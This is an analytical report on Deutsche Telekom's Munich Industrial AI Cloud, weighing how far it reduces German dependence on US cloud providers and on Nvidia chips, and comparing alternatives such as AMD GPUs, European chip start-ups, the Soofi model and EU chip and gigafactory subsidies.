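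Some other customers named in Telekom's publicity are weaker evidence. The Deutsche Telekom media kit also features contracts with Volkswagen and the software company Scheer, but these are for T Cloud Private and T Cloud Public respectively, not the Munich cloud. It describes EDAG, an engineering company that works for car makers, as relying on Telekom's "AI and Cloud Infrastructure", which may or may not include the Munich GPUs.

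### Did the work come from US providers?

Several early customers explained their decision in the release Schindera published in November 2025. Zhaopeng Chen of Agile Robots said the company's robot model needs vast amounts of data and immense computing power. Christian Piechnick of Wandelbots hoped to digitise factories and keep Europe attractive for manufacturing. Jacomo Corbo of PhysicsX mentioned strategic autonomy, and Sven Kruck of the drone maker Quantum Systems said customers demand sovereign technology. None of them said their company had left a US provider or planned to.

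The releases don't mention any customer that moved a large project from Amazon or Microsoft. Such a customer would have been very good publicity for Telekom, so the omission suggests that few, if any, have moved. It isn't proof, because companies rarely criticise a former supplier in public, especially one they may still use for something else.

The individual cases don't show whether work has moved from US clouds. Abolhassan said that Daimler Truck used to need seven days to test new vehicle functions and now needs less than one. The tests evidently ran on other computers before, but those could have been Daimler Truck's own. Siemens wants to use the service for its own work and to offer simulation software on it to customers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Those customers may previously have run simulations in their own data centres, and Siemens can keep selling the same software through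 US clouds.

Perplexity may be the clearest case of work that would otherwise run on a US cloud, although the company is itself American. It already had German users when it announced that it would answer their questions from Munich, so it must have been answering them from somewhere else before.

Even if the facility is fully used, customers cannot have moved more work from US providers than its 10,000 GPUs can do, and the true amount could be almost nothing. If all the GPUs are rented and a fifth of that capacity replaces US services, Germany's reliance has fallen by 2,000 GPUs' worth of work. Telekom could narrow the range by asking customers what they would have used otherwise and publishing the total capacity that replaced US services.

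US providers' sales would not show how much computing has moved to a European provider. If a German manufacturer gives up 500 GPUs at Amazon and moves the work to the Munich cloud while GPUs are scarce, Amazon can quickly rent those GPUs to someone else. Amazon then loses no revenue, although the manufacturer depends on it less.

#### What German companies say they want

Many companies seem to want to switch. In Bitkom's 2026 cloud survey, quoted in Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*, 85 per cent of companies said that Germany is too dependent on US cloud providers, and 80 per cent wanted large providers from Germany or Europe. Among companies that use the cloud or are considering it, 64 per cent said that geopolitical developments were making them rethink their cloud strategy.

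Far fewer (37 per cent) would accept disadvantages in functions, convenience or cost in return for a cloud that runs exclusively in Germany with special protection against foreign access. And 43 per cent said no European provider currently offers an equivalent for what they need. The Industrial AI Cloud can fill that gap only for AI work and simulations.

The same briefing also advertises that companies can combine Telekom's T Cloud, including the Industrial AI Cloud, with the US hyperscalers' services. A manufacturer might train a model in Munich with its secret design data and keep everything else at Microsoft. This would better protect its most sensitive data, but its bill from Microsoft might not change.

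#### What a GPU-hour has to cost

Price will influence how many companies switch. A flyer by T-Systems (2025) advertises an "attractive price" but gives no figure, so readers cannot compare it with the hyperscalers' prices.

If the 10,000 GPUs last five years, they can provide 438 million GPU-hours. If the first stage cost a billion euros, Telekom must charge about 2.30 euros per GPU-hour to recover the investment at full use, 3.80 euros at 60 per cent use, and almost 7 euros at a third. Electricity adds perhaps 30 cents, and staff, software licences and interest add more. These figures are averages for both kinds of GPU, so Telekom presumably charges more for a B200 and less for an RTX PRO card.

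Idle machines are therefore very expensive, so Telekom has a strong incentive to rent them to anyone who pays, whether or not their work has moved from a US provider.

### How capacity can rise while the share falls

Even if all the work in Munich had come from US providers, it would be a small part of the European cloud market. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Europeans spent 61 billion euros on cloud services in 2024. If Telekom rented out every Munich GPU all year for 4 euros an hour, it would earn about 350 million euros, or about 0.6 per cent of that amount.

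European providers tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their share fell from 29 to 15 per cent because the market grew sixfold, according to Synergy. The same could happen with AI computing in Germany, because the hyperscalers are investing there too. Amazon said in October 2026 that it would invest more than 16 billion euros in Germany in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *German Weekly*. Google announced 5.5 billion euros for cloud and AI infrastructure there, according to MyBusinessFuture's *Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Europe’s First Sovereign Industrial AI Cloud in Munich*.

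Amazon's figure is not limited to data centres, and the company also runs warehouses and a delivery business in Germany. But even a quarter of it would be 4 billion euros, more than three times what Telekom and its partners are spending on both stages in Munich. At the first stage's cost of 100,000 euros per GPU, that would pay for 40,000 GPUs.

The next table is only an illustration of how that would change market shares. It starts from the 20,000 rentable GPUs implied by Telekom's 50 per cent claim and assumes that US providers had 70 per cent of them, roughly the hyperscalers' share of European cloud business. It also assumes that the expansion adds 5,000 GPUs and that no other European company builds anything.

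| | European providers' GPUs | US providers' GPUs | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Munich opened | 6,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
| After the first stage | 16,000 | 14,000 | 53% |
| After the expansion and 40,000 new US GPUs | 21,000 | 54,000 | 28% |

In this example, European capacity grows to three and a half times its original size, but the European share still falls. The share falls whenever US providers grow by a larger factor than European ones. To do so here, US providers would have to add more than 35,000 GPUs, which would cost about 3.5 billion euros at Munich prices.

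The largest American sites show how easily the hyperscalers and their partners could do this. eWEEK compared the Munich project with Stargate, a data centre project for OpenAI in Texas. As of November 2025, the Texas project was planned to have about 450,000 GPUs, 45 times as many as Munich. Even if Telekom's expansion brought Munich's total to 20,000, that would be less than 5 per cent of the number planned for Texas.

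Whether the absolute number or the share matters more depends on the danger. A defence company that wants to train a model without involving a US provider needs enough GPUs in Munich, however many Amazon installs in Frankfurt. The share matters more if Washington might order American clouds to stop serving Germany, because it indicates how much of the country's AI work would stop. If the Munich data centre were sold out when that happened, companies that lost their American provider could not immediately move there unless Telekom had kept GPUs in reserve or existing customers gave theirs up.

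## Weigh the arguments about relying on a US chip supplier

Every GPU that Telekom adds in Munich gives German companies more computing from a European provider and is another sale for Nvidia. Telekom, Nvidia and several researchers regard American chips as compatible with sovereignty. Others reply that a country that can't replace its chip supplier is not sovereign at the chip layer, whoever runs the data centre. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what "sovereignty" means.

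### Control and choice instead of self-sufficiency

At Telekom's Digital X fair in Cologne in 2026, Höttges said that sovereignty for him meant control over data, processes and the use of technology, not protectionism or Germanness. Deutsche Telekom added that even a purely German platform would give customers little sovereignty if they could hardly get their data out. A company should therefore look for the dependencies that would leave it unable to act in a crisis, rather than simply buy as much German technology as possible.

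Antonio Krüger holds a similar view. In a podcast summarised in DFKI's *New AI infrastructure for industrial value creation in Germany*, he said that the aim of sovereignty in a globalised world is freedom of choice, and that it should not be confused with complete autonomy. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues also count managed interdependence as a form of sovereignty. The argument has a strong practical basis, because even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its best chips, so no country would count as sovereign if the test were self-sufficiency.

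The best reply applies this definition to the chips. Vish Nandlall, a technology strategist and former telecoms engineer, makes it in RCR Wireless' *What Deutsche Telekom’s AI factory reveals about Europe’s digital independence*. He takes his definition of digital sovereignty from a declaration that all EU member states signed in Berlin in November 2025, which describes it as the ability to act autonomously and choose one's own solutions freely. He rates the Munich facility "strong" on data, operations and software platform, but finds a "critical gap" in its processors. Although Telekom can decide how to run the data centre, it cannot choose a European GPU, because nobody makes one for commercial AI work on this scale.

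Nandlall thinks Telekom can influence Nvidia as a flagship European customer, but that influence is probably small. Nvidia's revenue was more than 200 billion dollars in its financial year to January 2026. Even if it had received the entire billion euros spent on the first stage, that would have been only about half a per cent of its revenue that year.

Krüger's own definition raises the same difficulty. He also said the goal is to avoid dependence on individual partners, but Telekom buys all its Munich GPUs from one supplier. Deutsche Telekom's *Tim Höttges at Hannover Messe* includes fewer dependencies on non-European providers among the company's levels of sovereignty. It lists four ways to reduce them: open standards, T Cloud Public, combining several clouds, and European initiatives such as the joint cloud project 8ra. These give customers more choice between clouds but do not give Telekom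 another source of GPUs.

Höttges has also called Munich "the maximum sovereignty you can get in Europe", according to TM Forum's *Can telcos turn digital sovereignty into revenues*. That is a defensible description of what a company could buy at this scale, but the most sovereign cloud available may still be very dependent. Höttges was using the point to press governments for business. A month after the opening, he said he did not yet see the state committing to be an anchor customer, although the German government had promised in June 2025 to be one. He said the European offer could not grow if public bodies went to Amazon to save a cent. He has a point, because a European cloud will remain available only if enough customers pay for it.

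### Owning machines, and having them now

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that countries should "own the production of their own intelligence". A buyer that owns its GPUs can keep using them after a dispute with the supplier, but they become outdated in about five years. In Munich, only Telekom and its partners are owners. The manufacturers rent computing capacity and would have to look elsewhere if Telekom could not replace its GPUs.

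The argument about time is stronger. Abolhassan wrote in *Europe's most modern AI factory* that every week of waiting widens the gap in the global AI race. CERRE, a Brussels think tank that doesn't sell GPUs, makes a similar point in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), arguing that falling further behind in innovation will threaten Europe's sovereignty even more. It cites Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers, as a warning, saying the project concentrated on reducing foreign dependence instead of building sustainable businesses. If German manufacturers waited years for a European GPU and lost their markets to Chinese competitors in the meantime, the European chip maker would also have fewer customers.

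One answer is that a country may be better off with an inferior capability, or none, than with one it cannot trust. Joseph Jarnecki describes this argument in *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, as part of a dispute over cloud and AI services for defence and national security. It is persuasive there, because an army needs its systems most during the kind of crisis in which a supplier might withdraw. It is much less persuasive for a company that simulates car crashes, which would lose money every day from slow simulations to guard against a US embargo that may never come.

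Abolhassan makes a better argument in his article. He says that sovereignty comes from designing technology, not just using it, and that "we must own the infrastructure and the software platforms" on which industrial AI runs. Munich partly meets that standard. Telekom owns the cloud platform, and SAP and Siemens own important applications, but Nvidia owns CUDA and Omniverse. The need for computing now is a good reason to buy Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't justify customers writing software that will run on nothing else in five years.

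### What Nvidia means by "sovereign AI"

Nvidia calls projects like Munich "sovereign AI", which it defines as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. The definition does not require the nation to design or make the chips, so a country that buys Nvidia's machines can meet it.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) examined posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to December 2025. Nvidia was working with more than ten governments, including those of India, Denmark and Japan, and held a "Sovereign AI Summit" at its annual conference. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs sovereign AI. In Japan he also lobbied for more electricity generation to power it.

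Nvidia used the same language about Munich. In *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Industrial AI Cloud*, Hacker called the service a direct path to sovereign AI and described Nvidia's AI Enterprise and Omniverse software as fully integrated into Telekom's cloud. Kühn reported that Nvidia vice-president Rev Lebaredian said at the opening that the service provided the sovereign infrastructure Europe needs.

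Nvidia can fairly say that it sells tools and leaves the buyer to handle the data and models and run the data centre. Its interests also partly coincide with Germany's. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, so Nvidia benefits if independent clouds such as Telekom's take business from them. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to keep supplying Telekom, but not to help Telekom become independent of it.

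### The comparison with sovereign oil

The computer scientist Yew, the historian Creasey and their colleagues think the history of oil shows what can go wrong when a foreign company sells sovereignty. Following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, they distinguish four kinds of sovereignty: control over what crosses a country's borders, effective authority within them, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. A company can offer a product that helps with one of these and advertise it as providing sovereignty in general. The Munich cloud, for example, helps to keep data in Germany but does not exclude American influence over the chips.

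The researchers then compare Nvidia's publicity with that of Aramco, which was an American company when it developed Saudi Arabia's oil. Aramco called its business a partnership and hired historians and political scientists to present it as a force for modernisation. This story helped the monarchy support its claims to territory and helped the company keep its access to the oil. The researchers argue that "sovereign AI" can work in the same way, letting governments show that they are doing something about technology while Nvidia finds sites, electricity and customers for its machines.

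They then argue that a country can gain rights on paper without gaining control. In Iran, the British company now called BP answered disputes over its concession with complicated royalty formulas. Negotiating these left less room to ask who should control the oil. Producing countries later won better contracts, but many could not scrutinise the companies' operations well enough to use their new authority.

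The last step concerns skills. Oil companies trained local workers to operate the companies' equipment but kept most research and engineering abroad, so countries that nationalised their oil still needed foreign experts. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's training programmes and in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models. NeMo is open source, but companies using it in production need Nvidia's AI Enterprise licence for every GPU.

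Deutsche Telekom is only a minor part of this argument. The researchers cite Hacker's blog post, *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany’s Sovereign AI*, as one of several examples of Nvidia's "partnership" language. They do not examine the Munich facility or its contracts, so their paper is not evidence that Nvidia has treated Telekom as the oil companies treated Iran.

#### Where the comparison holds for Munich

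The researchers acknowledge the main weakness of the comparison, which is that oil companies came to obtain a resource the host country had, whereas Nvidia is selling one. They reply that AI companies may still extract data and energy from their customers' countries. That seems a minor concern in Munich, where the facility is fairly small and Telekom promises to keep the data in Germany. Oil concessions also gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land, but Telekom runs the Munich site itself and has not announced any obligation to buy its next chips from Nvidia.

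In one respect, Germany is in a weaker position than the oil states were, because they had the oil. They kept the wells when they nationalised the industry, and in 1973 Arab producers could put pressure on the West by withholding supplies. If Germany nationalised the Munich facility, it would own ageing GPUs and still depend on Nvidia for new ones.

The comparison works best for skills. Agile Robots, for instance, plans to use Omniverse libraries to train and test its robots, according to Hacker. Its engineers will get better at robotics, but some of what they learn will be useful only with Nvidia's products. SOOFI is different because a finished language model can run on other makers' chips even if it was trained on Nvidia GPUs.

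Yew and colleagues suggest measuring this. After nationalisation, Aramco began scoring its suppliers on the training, research and wages they provided in Saudi Arabia. A score for Munich might include how many customers have run their software on another maker's chips, and how much of its training is specific to Nvidia. Telekom could collect both figures, which would be a better guide to Germany's future independence than the number of GPUs.

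### Does the label hide the dependence?

Some Europeans accuse US technology companies of "sovereignty-washing", or marketing services as sovereign when they keep Europe dependent. Yew and colleagues report that France's digital minister used the term at a cloud summit in 2025. The Dutch think tank Clingendael argues that American providers of "sovereign clouds" are adapting their existing business models to European political sensitivities while leaving the dependence in place.

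Three weeks after the Munich opening, the board of the EuroStack foundation, which campaigns for European technology, wrote to Chancellor Merz and two of his ministers. The letter, *Digitale Souveränität für Europa* (2026), warned that a continent that leaves its basic digital services to foreign providers is open to coercion, and asked the government to support a preference for European suppliers. The signatories included the economist Cristina Caffarra and Frank Karlitschek, founder of the German software company Nextcloud, and some of them run companies that would benefit from such a preference.

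These critics are concerned with US technology companies, not the Munich project. Clingendael writes about American cloud companies. The EuroStack letter blames three US corporations for controlling cloud infrastructure, AI computing and much business software, and mentions neither Nvidia nor Munich. Telekom's service is close to what the letter's signatories want. But the critics' argument about coercion also applies to chips, since a government can exert pressure by withholding hardware as well as services. In November 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be reserved for US companies, ARY News reported. Washington has not applied this to Germany, and a year later Telekom announced an expansion with newer Nvidia chips.

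The "sovereign" label could do harm in Munich even without deception. Marciniak points out that a market can offer many products that all depend on the same chip supplier. A manufacturer that divides its work between Amazon's Nvidia GPUs and Telekom's protects itself against trouble with either cloud, but not against trouble with Nvidia. If the label makes its managers think they have dealt with both risks, they may never test another chip.

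Telekom is open about using US chips. Its media briefing has a section called "US chips, German operation" and offers journalists an interview with a T-Systems manager on how sovereign European AI can be when the best chips are American. Slogans such as "Made in Germany" are less precise. The companies are taking advantage of the term "digital sovereignty", which has never had one meaning. Sarkar (2026) notes in *Searching for European Alternatives* that this ambiguity lets very different actors use the term for their own purposes.

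### Could Europe use ASML as leverage?

Another argument for compatibility is that the United States depends on Europe too. Ayedo's *Sovereign AI for Europe* points out that nobody can make modern GPUs without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. If Washington stopped chip deliveries to Germany, Europe could in theory stop delivering these machines.

The German government could not do this alone, because the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. Berlin has some influence through ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, but goods normally move between EU countries without an export licence, and holding back the suppliers' parts would hurt a Dutch company first. The EU has a law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, that allows export restrictions. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then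 have about two months to decide by qualified majority. The EU would then have to try to negotiate, so it would probably need more than half a year to act.

The effect would depend on what Europe stopped:

- **New machines.** Chip makers order them more than a year ahead. Existing machines would go on producing GPUs, so a ban would slow the growth of production but might not reduce it for a year or more.
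- **Maintenance and spare parts.** EUV machines need constant attention from ASML's engineers, so production could suffer within weeks or months. But the machines that make Nvidia's GPUs are mostly at TSMC in Taiwan. Europe would be punishing Taiwan for an American decision and cutting off its own supply of chips.
- **Deliveries to factories in the United States.** This would be better aimed, but most of Nvidia's production would continue in Taiwan.

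Washington could also retaliate against ASML. ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes key parts of the light source for the EUV machines. If Washington blocked their export, ASML could not complete new machines for anyone.

So far the United States has used ASML as leverage more successfully than Europe has. At Washington's urging, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, and the MATCH Act would extend American control to ASML's maintenance work in China. According to RUSI, the European Commission committed in June 2026 to joining Pax Silica, a US-led partnership that covers chips and export controls. Joining would make it harder for Europe to use ASML against the United States.

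A ban on finished chips can work much faster than a ban on the machines that make them, as a dispute in 2025 showed. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. Within weeks, carmakers were warning of stoppages, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's chips were cheap components that factories use up every day, whereas a data centre can run for years on the GPUs it already has. But if Nvidia stopped deliveries, Telekom's expansion plans would stop immediately, long before a ban on new ASML machines reduced the world's supply of GPUs.

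ASML is therefore more useful to Europe as a deterrent than as a means of retaliation. It offers some protection against a complete US chip embargo, an extreme and unlikely measure, because an American president would have to consider the damage to chip production everywhere. It offers Telekom almost no protection against a higher price, a late delivery or a new licence condition, because no European government would risk the world's chip supply over a few thousand GPUs in Munich.

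### Facts and definitions

Better information could settle some of these disagreements. Customers can test their software on other GPUs to find out how much of it runs only on Nvidia's. Telekom could disclose whether its contracts commit it to buying more from Nvidia. But nobody can say with confidence whether Washington would ever restrict chip sales to Germany.

Other disagreements are about what sovereignty means, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Höttges knows that the chips are American but calls the cloud sovereign because he means control over data and use. The German and French governments' joint definition includes hardware, so someone who follows it can agree with him about all the equipment and still think an important part of sovereignty is missing.

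Nandlall's argument is the hardest to weigh because it combines a forecast with a definition of sovereignty. Nandlall thinks the United States is unlikely to restrict GPU exports to Germany, but argues that sovereignty depends on what another government *could* do. The philosopher Philip Pettit draws a similar distinction about personal freedom. A servant whose kind master never interferes is free from interference, but is still in the master's power. An unused US power to restrict exports matters little to Germany if sovereignty means freedom from interference. But if sovereignty means not being in another government's power, Germany is not fully sovereign even while every delivery arrives on time, and friendly assurances from Washington don't change that.

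The two views lead to different spending decisions. On the first, buying more Nvidia GPUs for a German operator to run may be the best use of public money as long as relations with Washington are good. On the second, Germany should spend some of that money on another source of chips, even if those chips are slower or more expensive for years.

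## Compare the ways to reduce dependence on Nvidia

If Germany wants to pay for another source of chips, it has several options, which address different parts of the problem. A second chip supplier would protect Telekom against Nvidia's prices and delivery decisions, but only if customers' software runs on the new chips. A German language model protects its users if an American AI company withdraws its service, but it doesn't replace any GPUs.

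### Sparxity's chips for Munich

When Telekom presented the Munich expansion in November 2026, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced that the facility would in future also use chips from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, he wanted to strengthen technological sovereignty. The newspaper's report, from dpa, gives no number, date or manufacturer for the chips and does not include what they do. The company's name may refer to "sparsity", a way of saving energy by skipping calculations that would not change the result, but the name is weak evidence that the chips work this way.

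For now, this is a statement of intent. Telekom would learn something from running a hundred test chips beside 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, but its dependence on Nvidia would barely change. A few thousand chips that customers rent for ordinary work would be the data centre's first real alternative to Nvidia.

Dresden already has an unusual AI chip, SpiNNaker2. According to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*, Christian Mayr's group at the city's technical university led its development as part of the Human Brain Project, an EU research programme, and SpiNNcloud Systems, a company founded in 2021, now builds computers with it. It is unclear whether SpiNNcloud is connected with Sparxity. The university's own machine had 35,000 chips and over five million processor cores when it started running in April 2025 (Silicon Saxony, *TU Dresden*, 2025).

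Each SpiNNaker2 chip has about 150 small cores. Like nerve cells, they work mainly when a signal reaches them, and they can respond in less than a thousandth of a second, which could suit a robot that has to react to a sensor. A GPU applies the same calculation to large blocks of numbers at once, and developers train nearly all language models this way. To train a language model on SpiNNaker2, a customer would have to design a different kind of model. If Sparxity's chips are similar, they would complement the GPUs in Munich rather than replace them.

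### What Dresden's factories can make

A chip designed in Dresden might also be made there. The American company GlobalFoundries supplies the 22-nanometre process for SpiNNaker2. Smaller numbers generally mean smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip and each calculation uses less energy. TSMC makes Blackwell GPUs with a far more advanced 4-nanometre-class process.

GlobalFoundries plans to expand its Dresden plant and make chips with 7-nanometre performance there from 2028, according to *Globalfoundries will Chips mit 7-nm-Leistung in Dresden fertigen* (Braun, 2026). Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, used a 7-nanometre process, so Dresden would reach that level about eight years later. The new process is meant for chips that combine digital logic with analogue circuits, radio functions and memory, which machine tools and cars need more than data centres do.

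The city's other big project is ESMC, which is 70 per cent owned by TSMC and 10 per cent each by Bosch, Infineon and NXP. ESMC finished the shell of its factory in September 2026, two years after construction began (Dornig (2026), in *Richtfest für neue Mikrochip-Fabrik von ESMC in Dresden*). It plans to make chips using 12 to 28 nanometre processes, mainly for the car industry and other manufacturers.

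Making its chips in Dresden would protect Sparxity from a blockade of Taiwan. But an American or Taiwanese company would still control the factory, and the US foreign direct product rule could cover the chips. If Sparxity needs a more advanced process, it will probably have to use TSMC in Taiwan, as Nvidia does.

Other European designers face the same choice. The French company VSORA has designed a chip for running large AI models, and TSMC makes it. Axelera AI, a Dutch company, received up to 61.6 million euros from a European supercomputing programme in March 2025 to develop a chip called Titania by 2028. Both chips are for running trained models, not training them. Running models is a sensible place to start because it requires less communication between chips than training does, and customers who only want answers rarely care which processor produced them.

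Money is a bigger obstacle than talent. In June 2025, the European Innovation Council selected SpiNNcloud for 10 million euros in grant and investment funding. Nvidia spent about 12.9 billion dollars on research and development in its financial year to January 2025, or about 10 million euros every eight hours.

### AMD as a second supplier

AMD is the only other company that could soon supply Telekom with large numbers of general-purpose GPUs for training. European researchers already use its GPUs. The University of Stuttgart has run its Hunter supercomputer on AMD chips since early 2025. Researchers in Finland trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter language model, on 512 AMD GPUs in the LUMI supercomputer.

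If Telekom could also buy from AMD, it could negotiate on price and would not depend on one company's delivery decisions. But its dependence on the US government would hardly change, because a licence requirement for advanced GPUs would normally apply to both American suppliers. Telekom would be a small customer for AMD too. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD GPUs that use six gigawatts of electricity, about 300 times the 20 megawatts planned for Munich.

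The Chinese company Huawei also makes AI chips, but a German buyer might still be subject to US rules. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

A trial of AMD GPUs would be affordable. If each cost 50,000 euros, the earlier estimate for a B300, 500 of them would cost 25 million euros, a tenth of the budget for the Munich expansion. The greater risk is that nobody would rent them. Abolhassan says that even Nvidia's less popular cards in Munich are harder to sell, and customers would probably need more persuading to try another company's. The government could remove much of this risk by booking the AMD machines in advance for its own projects.

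### Moving software off CUDA

A second kind of chip helps only customers whose programs run on it. For software written directly in CUDA, moving to AMD involves four main steps:

1. **Take stock.** The company lists its own CUDA code, the Nvidia libraries it uses and the commercial programs that only their vendors can change.
2. **Translate.** AMD's free tool HIPIFY replaces CUDA commands with their equivalents in HIP, AMD's programming language. Engineers rewrite what it can't translate.
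3. **Check the results.** Nvidia's GPUs process threads, the small parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32, but most of AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. Code that assumes 32 can crash or, worse, produce a wrong number without any warning.
4. **Tune.** Engineers adjust how the program uses memory until it is fast enough.

AI coding agents can now do much of the code translation, so checking and tuning the code probably take more work than rewriting it. A crash simulation used to decide how thick a car door should be needs careful checks whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

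A December 2024 comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 by the research firm SemiAnalysis shows why the tuning matters. According to the manufacturers' specifications, the AMD chip was about a third faster at 16-bit calculations. But in the firm's test of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, it reached about 620 teraFLOPS, 14 per cent less than the H100's roughly 720. SemiAnalysis blamed immature software for much of AMD's trouble.

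AMD's software has improved without new hardware. In June 2025 AMD reported results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which its MI325X was up to 8 per cent faster than Nvidia's H200 at adapting a language model with 70 billion parameters. But AMD had a strong incentive to tune its software for that benchmark, and nobody has done the same for a pump maker's private simulation code. All four chips are also older than the Blackwell GPUs in Munich, so the results don't predict what a Munich customer would lose by switching from Nvidia today.

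Triton, an open-source programming language that OpenAI developed, avoids much of the translation. Developers write a calculation once, and Triton turns it into code for either company's GPUs. This works well for new AI programs, but a company with ten years of CUDA code would still have to rewrite it.

Omniverse is harder to leave because it needs Nvidia's RTX GPUs. It stores 3D scenes in OpenUSD, an open format from Pixar, so a manufacturer could move its factory model to another program. However, the manufacturer would lose the extensions and simulations its engineers had built with Nvidia's tools.

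Renting eight GPUs for a month to test programs on AMD would cost a customer about 23,000 euros, plus the engineers' time, at the 4 euros per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Munich. If the company's main program runs at 90 per cent of its Nvidia speed, the company has a usable fallback. If a vital program won't start at all, the company learns this before a crisis and can ask the vendor for a second version when it next renews the contract. The test may not help if the company never repeats it, because any later CUDA feature can break the portable version.

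### Soofi and dependence on foreign models

The language model Soofi addresses dependence on US model providers, not on Nvidia. A company that builds its products on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually accesses it over the internet, so the provider can raise the price, retire the model or, under US sanctions, close the account. A company can download the parameters of an open model such as Soofi and run them where it likes, and nobody can take its copy away.

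Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) has about 20 million euros from the German economy ministry. On 19 October 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert statements from the Science Media Center Germany, still described Soofi's release as coming soon. The model was training in Munich in November, according to Bernhard.

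The training uses Nvidia GPUs, but only for a limited time. Developers estimate the calculations needed to train a model as six times its parameters times the tokens it learns from. If all 100 billion parameters work on every token and the model learns from 10 trillion tokens, training takes

6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ calculations.

A thousand B200s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed would need about 77 days to train Soofi. At 8 bits per parameter, the trained model takes up about 100 gigabytes, so it would fit on a single AMD MI300X, which has 192 gigabytes of memory. If Nvidia stopped supplying Telekom after the release, companies could run Soofi on other chips, but its developers would still need thousands of fast GPUs to train a successor.

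Companies can already get this protection without Soofi by downloading models from American and Chinese developers or from Mistral in France. Abolhassan said that the Munich service offers 40 models. Soofi could add German and European developers who know how to build such a model, and open information about how they did it. A hospital or public authority may need that information to judge whether it can trust the model.

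Whether companies use Soofi may depend on its quality. Björn Ommer, who leads a research group at the University of Munich, argues that competing with the leading language models takes far more resources than developing other kinds of AI, and that running and securing language models adds to the cost. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, would focus less on ever larger language models and more on efficient models and uses such as robotics, where German industry has valuable data. If Soofi is much worse than its competitors, only companies that accept lower quality will use it, and the rest will keep paying for American models.

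### Subsidies for chip factories

The EU's main tool for reducing its dependence on foreign chips is the Chips Act of 2023, which made it easier for governments to subsidise new factories. The act aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, but in April 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a European Commission forecast of only 11.7 per cent. The Commission's planned revision of the act is known as Chips Act 2.0.

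ESMC is to receive up to 5 billion euros of public money for a German factory that can't make a modern GPU. In July 2026 the European Commission approved another 659 million euros for four German plants, which will produce silicon carbide wafers, power chips, measurement technology and detector chips, according to Elektronikpraxis' *659 Millionen Euro für vier neue Chipfabriken* (2026). German carmakers and electrical companies need these products, but none of the four plants will make AI processors.

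A more ambitious attempt was Intel's plan to make some of the world's most advanced chips in Magdeburg, for which the German government promised almost 10 billion euros. Intel abandoned the project in July 2025 because it was short of money and customers. The government had not yet paid, so Germany mainly lost time.

A factory for advanced GPUs would do more for independence than any other option, but it would take many years and probably cost tens of billions of euros. It would also need orders from a European company with a competitive design. Chips Act 2.0 would therefore help Munich sooner if it paid for chip design and guaranteed the first orders. If public bodies promised to rent 1,000 of a start-up's chips, the start-up could borrow against that promise and have TSMC make the chips until a European factory was ready.

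### The EU gigafactory tender

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a 20-billion-euro fund for four or five AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. At 50,000 euros per GPU, the chips for one site would cost about 5 billion euros. Telekom might bid to run one, preferably in Bavaria. As of 9 November 2026, when Höttges complained about the terms of the European tender, the company had not decided whether to invest.

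Bernhard reports two complaints from Höttges. Telekom had expected 30 to 35 per cent utilisation, but that figure now applied only to the computing part of the project, which lowered the maximum to 10 to 15 per cent. Operators would also have to keep 60 per cent of capacity free for the public sector. Höttges said that Telekom's investors could not currently finance this, although sites and electricity were not the limiting factors.

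He probably meant that public users would guarantee 10 to 15 per cent utilisation, since nobody would build a data centre intending to leave 85 per cent of it unused. On that reading, the operator would reserve 60 per cent of the capacity for public bodies, which would use only 10 to 15 per cent of the total. If the operator rented out the other 40 per cent but could not sell what public bodies left unused, it would earn money on only 50 to 55 per cent of the capacity. A GPU-hour in Munich that has to cost 2.30 euros at full use would then cost 4.20 to 4.60 euros.

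The Commission has a good reason to demand access. Von der Leyen promised that scientists and companies of every size would be able to use the gigafactories. Taxpayers would pay part of the cost, and without reserved capacity a few large customers could rent everything. Höttges is a possible bidder, so he has an interest in making the terms sound bad, and his figures leave out how much the public contribution would reduce the operator's costs.

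Reserving capacity for public use does not guarantee the operator any income. As a compromise, the operator could rent unused public capacity to companies for short periods, provided researchers and public bodies could reclaim it at a few weeks' notice. Public bodies could also commit to buying a minimum number of GPU-hours each year.

Either change would make a European gigafactory, and so a larger alternative to the hyperscalers, more likely, but would not reduce dependence on Nvidia. Höttges spoke of a site drawing hundreds of megawatts, and an operator that filled it with Nvidia GPUs would repeat Munich's dependence on a much larger scale. The tender could reduce that dependence by requiring a tenth of the capacity to run on another maker's chips. This would be about 10,000 GPUs per site, enough for software companies to take the second platform seriously.

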